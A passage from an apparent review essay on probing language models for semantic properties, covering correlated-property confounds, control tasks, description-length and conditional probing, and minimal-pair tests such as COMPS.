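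In the follow-up paper, Abdelhalim and colleagues report that by the middle layers a word's vector has lost much of its similarity to its original embedding. If so, results for layer 0 are a poor guide to the middle layers. The paper repeats the layer-0 results but does not extend them to later layers.

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) ran a more relevant test in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. They trained logistic regression probes for 278 properties from the McRae norms on 1,854 concepts. GPT-4o filled in the missing labels, which raised the number of concepts labelled "tastes good" from 28 to 335. Their language models included the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and DeBERTa v3, a relative of BERT. For these models, they averaged each noun's vectors over ten sentences and several layers, so the vectors reflected context.

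The score is F1 minus the F1 expected from random guessing, on a scale of 100. Gemma reached 49.8 and DeBERTa 45.5, compared with 39.1 for GloVe's fixed vectors. The newer models do better, but random guessing is a much easier baseline to beat than Sommerauer's chains because it doesn't account for similarity between concepts.

They ran the same probes on image models, and the results cast doubt on reading the scores as knowledge of properties. Swin-V2, which was trained on images without any text or labels, scored 47.0, and even an untrained image model with random weights scored 15.4. The trained image models did about as well as the language models, even on properties that concern an object's function or general knowledge about it. Pictures may contain more of this information than one would expect, but it is at least as likely that the models separate tools, foods and animals by how they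 look, and that the probes use those categories to predict the other properties.

Oneata and colleagues raise this problem themselves, pointing out that the things that taste good or sweet are all food and the things that eat grass are all animals.

As a first check, they calculated what share of each property's concepts fell into a single broad category and compared this with the probe scores. The correlation was 0.54 for both Gemma and DeBERTa and 0.56 for GloVe. For Gemma, the share accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in scores between properties. Sommerauer and Fokkens had found a similar pattern in word2vec with a different measure, and it persists in a larger model that takes context into account. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because models may really encode a property better when its concepts belong to one category, since texts about food, for instance, mention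 taste.

Oneata and colleagues also cite the 2018 result for "is dangerous" as evidence that word vectors reliably encode properties that cut across categories, although the 2022 thesis had already made that result look much weaker.

Researchers still study later layers, but mostly with other kinds of labels. *Where meaning lives* (2026) examines encoder and decoder language models layer by layer, using human reaction times for 9,966 words and ratings of those words on scales such as concreteness and emotional tone. These labels are useful for finding where in a model such information becomes decodable, but they do not test whether a probe for flying has learned to detect birds.

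Sommerauer's check of opposite-label neighbours could do that for Gemma or any larger model. The 1,854 concepts that Oneata and colleagues used should contain many more such neighbours than the 12 she had for flying.

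## Can better datasets and control tasks separate correlated properties?

If all the red things in a dataset are fruits and everything else is a green garden plant, a probe for "is red" can succeed by detecting fruit. In *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning*, Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen use this kind of example to argue that datasets should have positive examples from many categories and negative examples that resemble them, such as a penguin rather than a table to contrast with a seagull. Sommerauer later followed this design in her thesis.

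To find close negatives, they averaged the vectors of words that clearly have the property and collected the 200 words nearest to that average. Crowd workers would then decide which of these words have the property. The number of likely negatives varies a lot between properties. The list for "fly" had 58 words that probably have the property, 61 that probably don't and 61 undecided, while the list for "roll" had 4 that probably have it, 1 that probably doesn't and 115 undecided.

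Close negatives stop a probe from succeeding on a broad category alone. They are also likely to lie near the probe's boundary, and a lemma by Kumar and colleagues shows that exceptions to the correlation there can keep the probe from giving unwanted weight to the correlated feature. But Sommerauer concedes that such controls can't eliminate every correlation, and her later probes for flying still seem to have relied on narrow categories.

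Holding a whole category out of training is a better way to stop a probe from relying on narrow categories such as birds. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe tested on "robin" has usually trained on "sparrow". If it trains only on animals and then has to separate helicopters and gliders from trams and submarines, recognizing birds doesn't help. The held-out category must contain both fliers and non-fliers, or the probe could score well by giving every vehicle the same answer. Success would be good evidence that the probe detects something birds and aircraft share, although this could be having wings rather than flight. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model might use different directions in its activation space to represent flight in birds and in aircraft.

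Better datasets and control tasks can't separate "can breathe" from "is an animal", because the two properties have the same label for every concept and therefore for every subset of concepts. If a researcher held out all the birds, a probe that detects animals would still correctly classify every bird as able to breathe.

### Scoring the exceptions separately

If the dataset contains exceptions to the correlation, a researcher can also keep it unchanged and report the probe's accuracy on the exceptions separately. A probe that detects only the correlated property gets every exception wrong. In the earlier example, the animal detector was right about tails for 93.9 percent of the 521 concepts, but for none of the 32 tailless animals.

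The exceptions need a comparison group, though, because all 32 lack a tail and a probe that always answers "no" gets them all right. Reporting accuracy for each combination of the two labels is safer. The animal detector scores 100 percent on animals with tails, 0 percent on animals without them and 100 percent on everything else. Holstege and colleagues use the lowest accuracy across such groups, called worst-group accuracy, as their main measure.

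Klein points out that a probe for bad food would look like a perfect detector of good service when tested on restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and the service disagree. He therefore treats the score on such reviews as a stress test, to be read alongside the ordinary score.

The bigger problem is precision. If a probe's true accuracy on exceptions is $a$ and there are $n$ of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

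$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Sommerauer's probe for "fly" was right about 5 of the 12 exceptions, the test words whose nearest training word had the opposite label. With 12 exceptions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the probe's accuracy on exceptions runs from about 19 to 68 percent, so the probe could be relying mostly on similarity or could be working fairly well without it. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 exceptions. Sommerauer's totals over all 21 properties have a standard error of about 3 points, but they describe the probes as a group and can't show whether the one for "fly" works.

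### Training that discourages the shortcut

Researchers can also use exceptions in training, for example by rebalancing the data until the two properties are uncorrelated. For tails, this again means training only on animals, and using equal numbers of each label would leave just 64 of the 521 concepts.

Even perfectly balanced data may not be enough, because two properties that are uncorrelated in the labels can still be correlated in the model's representation. When Klein trained probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service were uncorrelated, rewriting the opinion of the food still moved the service score of the near-best Qwen probes by 2 to 28 percent of the gap between good and bad service. The directions for the two opinions in the models' vectors were also similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.83.

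Klein also tried erasing the correlated property. Among reviews with the same opinion of the service, he computed the average difference between the vectors of reviews that liked the food and those that didn't. He removed that direction from the vectors before training the probe. He then compared three ways of choosing a probe, using correlated training data throughout. The table shows how far rewriting the correlated property moved the probe's score, as a percentage of the gap between its two classes:

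| probe chosen by | service, Qwen | service, Gemma | surgeon or nurse, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary score | 69 | 41 | 22 |
| score on exceptions | 54 | 26 | 13 |
| score on exceptions, with erased probes allowed | 34 | 11 | 3 |

These methods lowered the ordinary score (AUC) by at most 0.012 on average. They require labels for the correlated property, so researchers must first suspect that property. Whitening doesn't require these labels, but its results are mixed. Holstege and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on bird pictures in which the type of bird was correlated with the background, but made no significant difference on sentence pairs in which contradiction was correlated with negation words. They suggest that negation may not be one of the high-variance features that whitening scales down. "Is an animal" probably is a high-variance feature,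 so whitening might help more with property norms than it did with negation.

Erasure fails for coextensive properties because its first step can't be carried out. Everything that can breathe is an animal, so there is no difference between animals and non-animals to compute among things that can breathe. Removing the overall difference between animals and everything else would also remove whatever separates things that can breathe from things that can't.

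### Why random labels miss the problem

The best-known check on probes is meant to detect whether a probe has learned a task by itself, without help from the model, rather than to separate correlated properties. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applies it to part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag.

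On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the control task showed that the larger one could also memorise most of the random tags.

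An animal detector can do far better on "has a tail" than on random labels without memorising anything, because being an animal is real structure in the vectors that carries over to new concepts. Random labels are also a very weak test in property norms. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words it has already met in training. Each concept in the norms is a single row, so every test concept is new, and even a probe with unlimited memory can only guess its random label. With 120 ones among 521 labels, the best guess is always "no", which is right 77.0 percent of the time. The animal detector's selectivity for tails is therefore at least 16.9 points, although it has learned nothing about tails.

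Coextensive properties also have identical selectivity, since the same random labels can serve for both.

High selectivity is therefore easy to overinterpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to indicate that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure decodability by selectivity while following two models through training, and describe it as isolating what the concept itself contributes. Selectivity does remove the contribution of memorised words, a reasonable concern for their tasks, but it doesn't remove the contribution of other properties.

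### Shuffling labels within a category

A control task can target a correlated property if its made-up labels preserve the correlation. Sommerauer did this for general similarity by using chains of similar words, and some recent work does it for specific confounds.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position stays exactly as informative as before. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to probes for word categories,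 shuffling labels among words with similar frequency, length and other surface features.

The equivalent control for tails shuffles the 120 positive labels among the 152 animals and leaves every non-animal labeled zero. An animal detector, which answers "yes" to every animal and "no" to everything else, is right 93.9 percent of the time on both the shuffled and the real labels. Its selectivity therefore drops from at least 16.9 points to zero, as it should. A probe with positive selectivity on this control must have detected some difference between animals with tails and animals without.

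That difference could still be whether the animal has a backbone, because the control accounts only for the category within which the researcher shuffled the labels. For "can breathe", shuffling changes nothing because all 152 animals have a 1. The control labels are therefore identical to the real labels, and selectivity is zero regardless of how much information about breathing the model encodes.

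### Charging for complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the cost of sending a message. Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a trained probe and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

$$L = L_{\text{probe}} - \sum_{c} \log_2 p(y(c) \mid h(c))$$

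The sum is small when the probe gives the right labels high probability, and $L_{\text{probe}}$ is small when the probe is simple. In another version, Alice sends the labels in batches and both of them retrain the probe after each batch, so a pattern that takes few examples to learn gives a short message. Voita and Titov tested both versions on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. These are the results for the version that sends the probe, with message lengths in thousands of bits:

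| ELMo layer | accuracy, real tags | accuracy, random tags | length, real tags | length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the message for the real tags is much shorter. Researchers can therefore use message length to distinguish a real pattern from a memorised list without tuning the probe's size.

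However, a correlated property is a real pattern, and often a simple one. If Bob knows only that 120 of the 521 concepts have a tail, Alice needs about 406 bits to send him the labels. If he also has a perfect animal detector, she needs to send labels only for the 152 animals, which takes about 113 bits plus the bits needed to describe the detector. A probe that separates the tailed animals from the tailless ones can save at most another 113 bits. If describing that distinction takes more bits than this, the shortest message uses the animal detector and lists the exceptions. Penalizing complexity can thus favour the correlated property. If two properties apply to exactly the same concepts, Alice sends the same labels for both, and the message has the same length.

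Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, question whether probes need such a penalty. In edge probing tests, a probe uses the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence to label them, for example as a person's name. Critics had noticed that probes often did about as well on an untrained model as on a trained one, and attributed this to the probes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 of the datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, memorising the training items was enough to label 97 percent of the test items correctly.

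They removed the test items that memorisation could solve. On that dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 14 percent to 83.3 percent with BERT's vectors, and by 62 percent to 24.8 percent with those of an untrained BERT. The untrained models had the larger drop in 11 of the 17 datasets. An ordinary linear probe could therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one once those items were removed. Their theoretical case against description length is less convincing, because it considers only the bits needed to describe the probe and ignores the bits needed to correct its mistakes, which do depend on the vectors.

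Their method is to identify a shortcut and score only the test items that the shortcut gets wrong. Thousands of items can remain when the shortcut is memorisation, but when it is "is an animal", only 32 items remain for having a tail and none remain for breathing.

### What the vector adds to the category

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues for using the most powerful probe available. It treats probing as estimating mutual information, a view that, taken literally, makes property norms uninformative. Each noun has its own vector, so an unlimited probe could recognise the noun and look up its label. The mutual information would then equal the whole uncertainty in the labels, about 0.78 bits per concept for tails, whichever model supplied the vectors. Random labels with the same number of ones would give the same result.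 Pimentel and colleagues prove a similar result for sentences and doubt that probing is a sensible way to study representations.

They do offer a useful comparison, which they call the gain. It subtracts the information that remains after a function $c$ has thrown part of the representation away:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y; V) - I(Y; c(V))$$

Their $c$ kept the word's identity and discarded its context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's full vectors gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages, so most of the information was already in the word. For property norms, $c$ could instead keep only whether the noun names an animal. The gain for tails would then be at most 0.22 of the 0.78 bits.

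*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it, requires comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. But subtracting one score from another can mislead if the two inputs are useful for different cases. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a representation that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score below a baseline that uses each word's usual tag, so the difference would be negative even though the representation contains information that the baseline lacks.

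Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives $B$ together with the vector, and the other receives $B$ together with a string of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

If performance means the number of bits the probe saves, this estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of permitted probes, such as all linear ones, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty that remains after using the best probe in that set. Restricting the probe avoids the problem of unlimited lookup. Using the input layer as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information persisted much deeper into RoBERTa than the ordinary comparison suggested. The information that faded in later layers was the part that the input layer already supplied.

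With the category label as $B$, the same calculation would suit property norms. An animal detector adds nothing to a label that already identifies the animals, so it would get no credit for tails, and a vector that fully determined which animals have tails would add 0.22 bits per concept. For "can breathe", $B$ and $Y$ are the same column. A probe can copy its answer from $B$, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = 0$. Adding the vector can't reduce the uncertainty below zero, so

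$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The result is zero by construction, for every model and every layer, and says nothing about whether the model knows that animals breathe.

The choice of $B$ also matters for partly correlated properties. If $B$ identifies only animals, information about backbones will count as added information about tails. A researcher can add labels for vertebrates, then mammals, then rodents, but each addition leaves less for the vector to explain. If $B$ names the concept itself, the vector can't add information about any property. The estimates become unreliable well before that point, because only the 152 animals provide information about tails beyond the category, whereas Hewitt and colleagues had large collections of labelled sentences. A probe with hundreds of extra inputs may overfit the training animals and do worse on held-out ones than a probe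 given only the category label.

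## Does putting the property into words give a better test?

Misra and colleagues replace the probe with a comparison of probabilities. To test what a model knows about flying, they look at the probability it gives to the words "can fly." after "A robin" and after "A penguin". The model passes if

$$\log p(\text{can fly.} \mid \text{A robin}) > \log p(\text{can fly.} \mid \text{A penguin})$$

Two sentences that differ in a single element like this form a minimal pair. Testing a model with them doesn't require training a classifier, and the property is part of the input. Testing "can breathe" instead of "is an animal" gives the model different words, so it can pass one test and fail the other even though the two properties have identical labels. This avoids the problem that led Misra and colleagues to reject probes.

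Earlier researchers had also put properties into words, but as fill-in-the-blank questions. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, gave RoBERTa the sentence "Everyone knows that a bear has ___" and recorded which words it predicted. The five most probable were teeth, claws, eyes, ears and horns. Fur, which 27 people had listed for bears in the Cambridge norms, was not among them. Many words can correctly fill the blank, so this doesn't show that RoBERTa represents bears as hairless. The blank also holds only one word, so longer properties such as "is found in forests" don't fit. A minimal pair can contain a phrase of any length, and it has one right answer.

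### Easy and hard comparisons

The COMPS dataset contains 49,280 pairs covering the 3,645 properties of XCSLB. For each property, Misra and colleagues selected at most ten concepts that have it and matched each one with four that don't. They chose three of the four to resemble the original concept. One is close to it in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories, one shares many properties with it in XCSLB, and one has a similar GloVe vector. They chose the fourth at random. For zebra and "has striped patterns", the four are horse, deer, giraffe and bat.

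They tested 22 models, from an 11-million-parameter version of ALBERT to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. With random concepts, even the weakest model was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With similar concepts, the best model reached only 76 percent.

A stricter score counts a concept and property as correct only if the model gets all four comparisons right. Guessing would do this 6.25 percent of the time, and GPT-J, the best model, did it 53 percent of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got even the three similar comparisons all right at most 44 percent of the time ($0.76^3$), so its mistakes cluster on particular concepts or properties.

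Using similar concepts improves on an ordinary probing dataset. In the earlier illustration, 120 of the 152 animals have a tail and nothing else does. A model that merely links "has a tail" with animals, and guesses when both concepts are animals, would be right in about 96 percent of the random pairs, because 369 of the 401 concepts without a tail aren't animals. It would be right only half the time when the other concept is a tailless animal. Choosing similar concepts brings these exceptions into the test even if nobody suspects in advance that the model is relying on whether a concept is an animal.

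### Invented names and distractors

A model might pass because "a robin can fly" appeared many times in its training data. To rule this out, Misra and colleagues introduced a made-up creature: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." They compared this with the same text about a penguin, using 13,888 pairs about animals. A harder version introduces a wug as a robin and a dax as a penguin, then concludes that one of them can fly. The model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax".

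The table shows the average accuracy of the 22 models, along with GPT-J's scores for one example. The property is "has hooves", the right animal is a horse and the wrong one is a dog. A score closer to zero means a higher probability.

| test | GPT-J, horse | GPT-J, dog | average accuracy, 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| real names (animals only) | −3.83 | −4.96 | 67.1% |
| one invented name | −2.15 | −3.39 | 68.9% |
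| two invented names, wrong animal first | −2.92 | −2.90 | 59.2% |
| two invented names, wrong animal last | −3.62 | −3.09 | 47.2% |

GPT-J links hooves with horses in the first two tests, but assigns them to the dog when both animals appear. The order of the animals matters a good deal. A model that always assigned the property to the animal mentioned last would score 100 percent in the third test and 0 in the fourth. The average scores on these two tests have a mean of 53.2 percent, barely above guessing. Among pairs that GPT-J got right with real names, it scored 26 points below chance when the wrong animal came last. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 91 percent on a smaller sample with one invented name, but it also fell below chance when the wrong animal came last.

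Misra and colleagues also found that when models failed a pair with real names, they still passed the version with one invented name 41.3 percent of the time. They call these passes spurious, because a model that doesn't prefer "can fly" for robins apparently has no basis for preferring it for a wug that is a robin. The figure shows that the verdict depends on the wording, but it isn't a sign of a hidden shortcut, since random guessing would pass 50 percent of the pairs. Combined with the averages in the table, it implies that the two versions agree on only about three quarters of the pairs.

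### Bear against bottle

The argument for minimal pairs began with properties like "can breathe", but similar concepts can't help test these properties. Everything in the dataset that lacks "can breathe" is a non-animal. Misra and colleagues give bear and bottle as a random pair, and the three similar concepts for bear can't be animals either. A model that merely links "can breathe" with animals will pass all four comparisons, so the strict score is no stricter here than the easy one.

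For a given animal, the three similar concepts are also the same whether the property is "can breathe" or "is an animal", because the method picks the nearest concept outside the same set, so the two tests differ only in the phrase. That difference is enough to detect a model that has never connected breathing with animals, which no probe on noun vectors could do, but not to show that a model knows anything about breathing beyond the kind of noun the phrase goes with.

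The scoring rule itself explains why. Write $\phi$ for the property phrase and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two concepts. The difference between the two scores is

$$\log p(\phi \mid c_1) - \log p(\phi \mid c_2) = \log \frac{p(\phi \mid c_1)}{p(\phi)} - \log \frac{p(\phi \mid c_2)}{p(\phi)}$$

Each term on the right is the pointwise mutual information between a noun and the phrase, a standard measure of how strongly two expressions are associated. A model passes whenever it associates the phrase more strongly with the correct noun. Knowledge of the property would produce this association, but so would training on a lot of text in which breathing and animals occur together.

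This test checks whether a model picks out the right nouns, and the florping example again counts against equating that with knowledge of breathing. A model trained on a few hundred sentences in which dogs, snails and herons florp would pass without any information about what florping is. It might pass even if the verb never appeared in its training data, since English sentences about animals probably continue with an action more often than sentences about bottles do. Running COMPS with made-up verbs would show how much of the score for "can breathe" comes from that difference.

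A researcher could also keep the animal fixed and test what follows from the property, for example by comparing the probability of "It fainted." after "The bear stopped breathing." and after "The bear stopped growing." Both texts are about a bear, so a link between breathing and animals couldn't explain a difference in probability. A link between breathing and fainting could, so this test still doesn't separate knowledge from association in general. But it does separate breathing from growing, even though neither property has exceptions in the dataset.

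Combining concepts can also make the usual association misleading. Apples are red, but a peeled apple isn't. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) tests models on such phrases, including phrases with a property that neither part has alone. Models up to OpenAI's o1 (2024) had trouble inventing phrases of this last kind and often used a word that already had the property.

### Probability, truth and wording

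Researchers used minimal pairs to test grammar long before Misra and colleagues applied them to concepts. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a pair isolates grammar only if both sentences convey nearly the same message. This is because the probability of a sentence depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to express its message. For example, GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom have reason to mention more than one moon.

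COMPS pairs can't meet that condition, because "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" are both grammatical and convey different messages. If the account is right, the comparison measures how likely people are to say "can fly" after each noun. That likelihood often agrees with the truth, but not always. English has a stock phrase about pigs flying, so a model could assign "can fly" a higher probability after "A pig" than after the name of an obscure beetle, whatever it has learned about pigs.

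Hu and colleagues also predict that no single probability cutoff will neatly separate good sentences from bad ones. The same probably holds for true and false sentences. So if a model passes the test comparing a bear with a bottle, that shows only that it assigns breathing a higher probability for the bear, not that it treats "A bear can breathe" as true.

COMPS handles word frequency rather well. It scores the same phrase both times and takes the noun as given, so a rare noun isn't penalised for being rare. Scoring the whole sentence would bring the problem back, because

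$$\log p(\text{A whisk adds air}) = \log p(\text{A whisk}) + \log p(\text{adds air} \mid \text{A whisk})$$

"Cup" is a much more common word than "whisk", so a model could assign a higher probability to "A cup adds air" than to "A whisk adds air" even if it has learned that whisks add air and cups don't.

Word frequency and length can badly distort other tests. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models scored about 42 percent on a test of tracking objects in a text, far above the nominal chance level, because the answer options differed in length and word frequency. The fixed phrase in COMPS should prevent this, and running an untrained model on COMPS would be an easy way to check.

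When Misra and colleagues replaced "wug" and "dax" with other made-up words, the models gave the same verdict on 93 percent of the pairs with one invented name, but on only about 73 percent of those with two. Changing "A wug is a robin" to "A wug is a type of robin" left 90 percent of all verdicts unchanged. Both checks changed how the text introduces the creature, so they don't show whether "breathes" or "is able to breathe" would give the same result as "can breathe".

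The results for single properties are also imprecise. COMPS has about 14 pairs per property on average, so if a model's true accuracy on a property is 70 percent, the standard error is about 12 points. "Can breathe" has at most ten animals and 40 pairs, so the standard error is still about 7 points, or more because the pairs share animals. A difference of ten points between "can breathe" and "can grow" could easily be chance. The two properties can get different scores with this method, but measuring the difference would take more pairs or several phrasings.

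Misra and colleagues list further limits. The models saw no instructions or examples, so when a model fails, the unfamiliar format may be the cause. Nobody tested whether the distractors also mislead people. A test of behaviour also can't establish what happens inside the model.

### Giving the sentence to a probe

Probes can also be given the property in words. Some of the early studies already gave the classifier a sentence that names the property, so the proof of equal scores does not apply to them. The vector for such a sentence is $h(c, p)$, where $c$ is the concept and $p$ is the property.

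How much this helps depends on whether the model combines the noun and the phrase or merely stores both. Suppose it merely stores both, so that the sentence vector is the sum of a part for the noun and a part for the phrase:

$$h(c, p) = u(c) + v(p)$$

A separate linear probe for "can breathe" then computes $w \cdot u(c) + w \cdot v(p) + b$. Every input sentence for this probe contains the same phrase, so $w \cdot v(p)$ is a constant that can be included in $b$. The probe is again only classifying nouns, and "can breathe" and "is an animal" again get equal scores, although their inputs differ.

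Training one probe on all the properties removes this shortcut. With additive vectors, the probe's scores for the two sentences in a pair differ by $w \cdot (u(c_1) - u(c_2))$, whatever the property is. The probe can do better than chance only if some nouns appear mostly in true sentences and others mostly in false ones. A model that combines noun and phrase gives the probe more information, but it also lets the probe learn from the labels. After training on "A snail can breathe" (true) and "A kettle can breathe" (false), the probe may only need to recognise an animal noun followed by a phrase about breathing.

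| how researchers train the probe | shortcut that remains |
|---|---|
| a separate probe for each property | sort the nouns and ignore the phrase |
| one probe, with every property in both training and test data | learn from the labels which nouns go with which phrases |
| one probe, tested on properties it did not train on | detect how well the noun and the phrase go together |

The last design is the most convincing because the labels contain no information about which things breathe. If the probe succeeds, that information must come from the model. The objection about bear and bottle still applies, though, since the probe could succeed by using a general signal that "bear" and "breathe" belong together. Researchers use much the same design to train probes to detect true statements.

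He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained probes on whole COMPS sentences. They used six models, the ordinary and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and took the vector at the last word of each sentence. A logistic regression then labelled the sentence as acceptable or not. To correct for what a probe can learn by itself, they also trained it on random vectors, one fixed vector per sentence. If $F$ is the F1 with the model's vectors and $R$ the F1 with random ones, their formula simplifies to

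$$\text{score} = 2F(1 - R)$$

With $R = 0.5$ the score is just $F$. If the random vectors reach 0.6, an F1 of 0.9 shrinks to 0.72.

This correction catches a probe that memorises sentences occurring in more than one pair. It misses the shortcuts in the table, because the random vectors for "A bear can breathe" and "A snail can breathe" have nothing in common. A better baseline would give each noun and each phrase its own random vector and join the two, so the probe could learn which nouns tend to appear in true sentences.

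He et al. found that probes generally scored higher than direct comparisons of sentence probability, which scored higher than asking the model questions. On syntax, the averages were 97 percent for probes and 56.1 percent for questions. All the methods gave lower scores for concepts than for grammar. He et al. conclude that models know more than their output probabilities show, and suggest that probes could serve as the ground truth.

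For concepts, this conclusion is premature. The probe learned from thousands of labelled sentences while the probability test used none, so the labels may explain part of the probe's lead. He and colleagues also describe comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which puts the sentence with the rarer noun at a disadvantage.

Their follow-up, *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025), translated the concepts and properties into 17 languages and tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model did well when the wrong concept was unrelated to the right one (a wren instead of a toaster for heating food) and clearly worse when it was similar (a coffee maker instead of a toaster). Scores were lower in languages with less training text, even though the facts were the same. Probe scores and direct probabilities rose and fell together across the types of wrong concept.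 The two methods may measure the same knowledge, or unrelated nouns may make both tests easy.

### Models since 2022

The failures with two invented names depended heavily on the set-up. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models up to six solved examples before each test. A test item might introduce a wug as a beaver and a dax as a gorilla, then compare the two on the property "has a flat tail". The examples used different animals, properties and invented words from those in the test, so a model could not copy the answers.

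If the right creature always came first in the examples, a model could answer by copying its position. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald therefore made sets of examples in which the right creature always came first and sets in which it always came last. With each set, they tested models on items that followed the same order and items that reversed it. A model that had picked up only the position would do well when the order was the same and badly when it was reversed.

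Without examples, the models that had not been trained to follow instructions performed at chance on average, even when the researchers added an instruction. With examples, many of them improved to about the level they reached with real animal names. The original failures were therefore not good evidence that models can't pass a property on to a new creature.

The improvement was less reliable when the researchers turned the same items into questions such as "Which one of them has a flat tail?" GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B mostly chose the creature in the same position as the answer in the examples. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B mostly did not. The four models trained to follow instructions stayed above chance on both versions, although the OLMo model still favoured whichever creature came first. The largest of the 12 models has 13 billion parameters, and far more capable models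 have appeared since, so these failures don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

COMPS is still used to test small models, including in the BabyLM challenge, where teams train models on no more text than a child might hear. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports COMPS accuracies between 55.9 and 59.2 percent for models trained on 100 million words. The same models scored 75 to 81 percent on a grammar test that also uses minimal pairs. Evidently models learn much more about grammar than about what things are like from 100 million words.

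*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at 19 points during its training. The model's COMPS accuracy levelled off fairly early, while its score on EWoK, a test of knowledge about things like physical and social relations, rose more gradually. If associations between nouns and phrases are enough to pass most COMPS items, one would expect an early plateau, but simple facts about animals and tools may also just be easier to learn.

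### Properties that no text mentions

All these tests use real properties, so the model may have read about them. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) made up a property instead and asked four instruction-trained models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The training text doesn't link robins to daxing, so the model has to use the connection between robins and birds.

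Half of the 4,032 questions involved a member of the category and half did not. Some non-members were similar to the category, such as a bee for birds or a headlight for vehicles. The models answered between 79 and 90 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and how the researchers measured similarity.

Rodriguez and colleagues also ran a check that a model could not pass just by linking a phrase to a category. They told the models that birds are daxable and then asked whether robins "have feps". The right answer is no, because the premise doesn't mention feps. A model that said yes whenever the second noun belonged to the category would be right only about half the time. The four models were right between 83 and 98 percent of the time, so they were mostly responding to the property as well as the category.

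The models were also responding to similarity. Their probability of answering "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a measure of similarity derived from people's judgements about objects. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the part of the model's vectors responsible for the answers and concluded that category and similarity are entangled there. So even a test with a made-up property doesn't show whether a model extends the property to robins because they are birds or because they are much like other birds.

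*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) shows how such inferences arise during ordinary training. The researchers invented eight creatures and their properties, then mixed sentences about them into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The creatures formed a family tree that no sentence stated. The only sign of it was that creatures on the same branch had more properties in common.

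For the test, the researchers picked a pair of closest relatives. One of them appeared in training with a further property $P$, and its relative $E$ never did. Each creature outside the pair also had a property of its own, which likewise never appeared with $E$. If $C$ is the set of these control properties, the measure is

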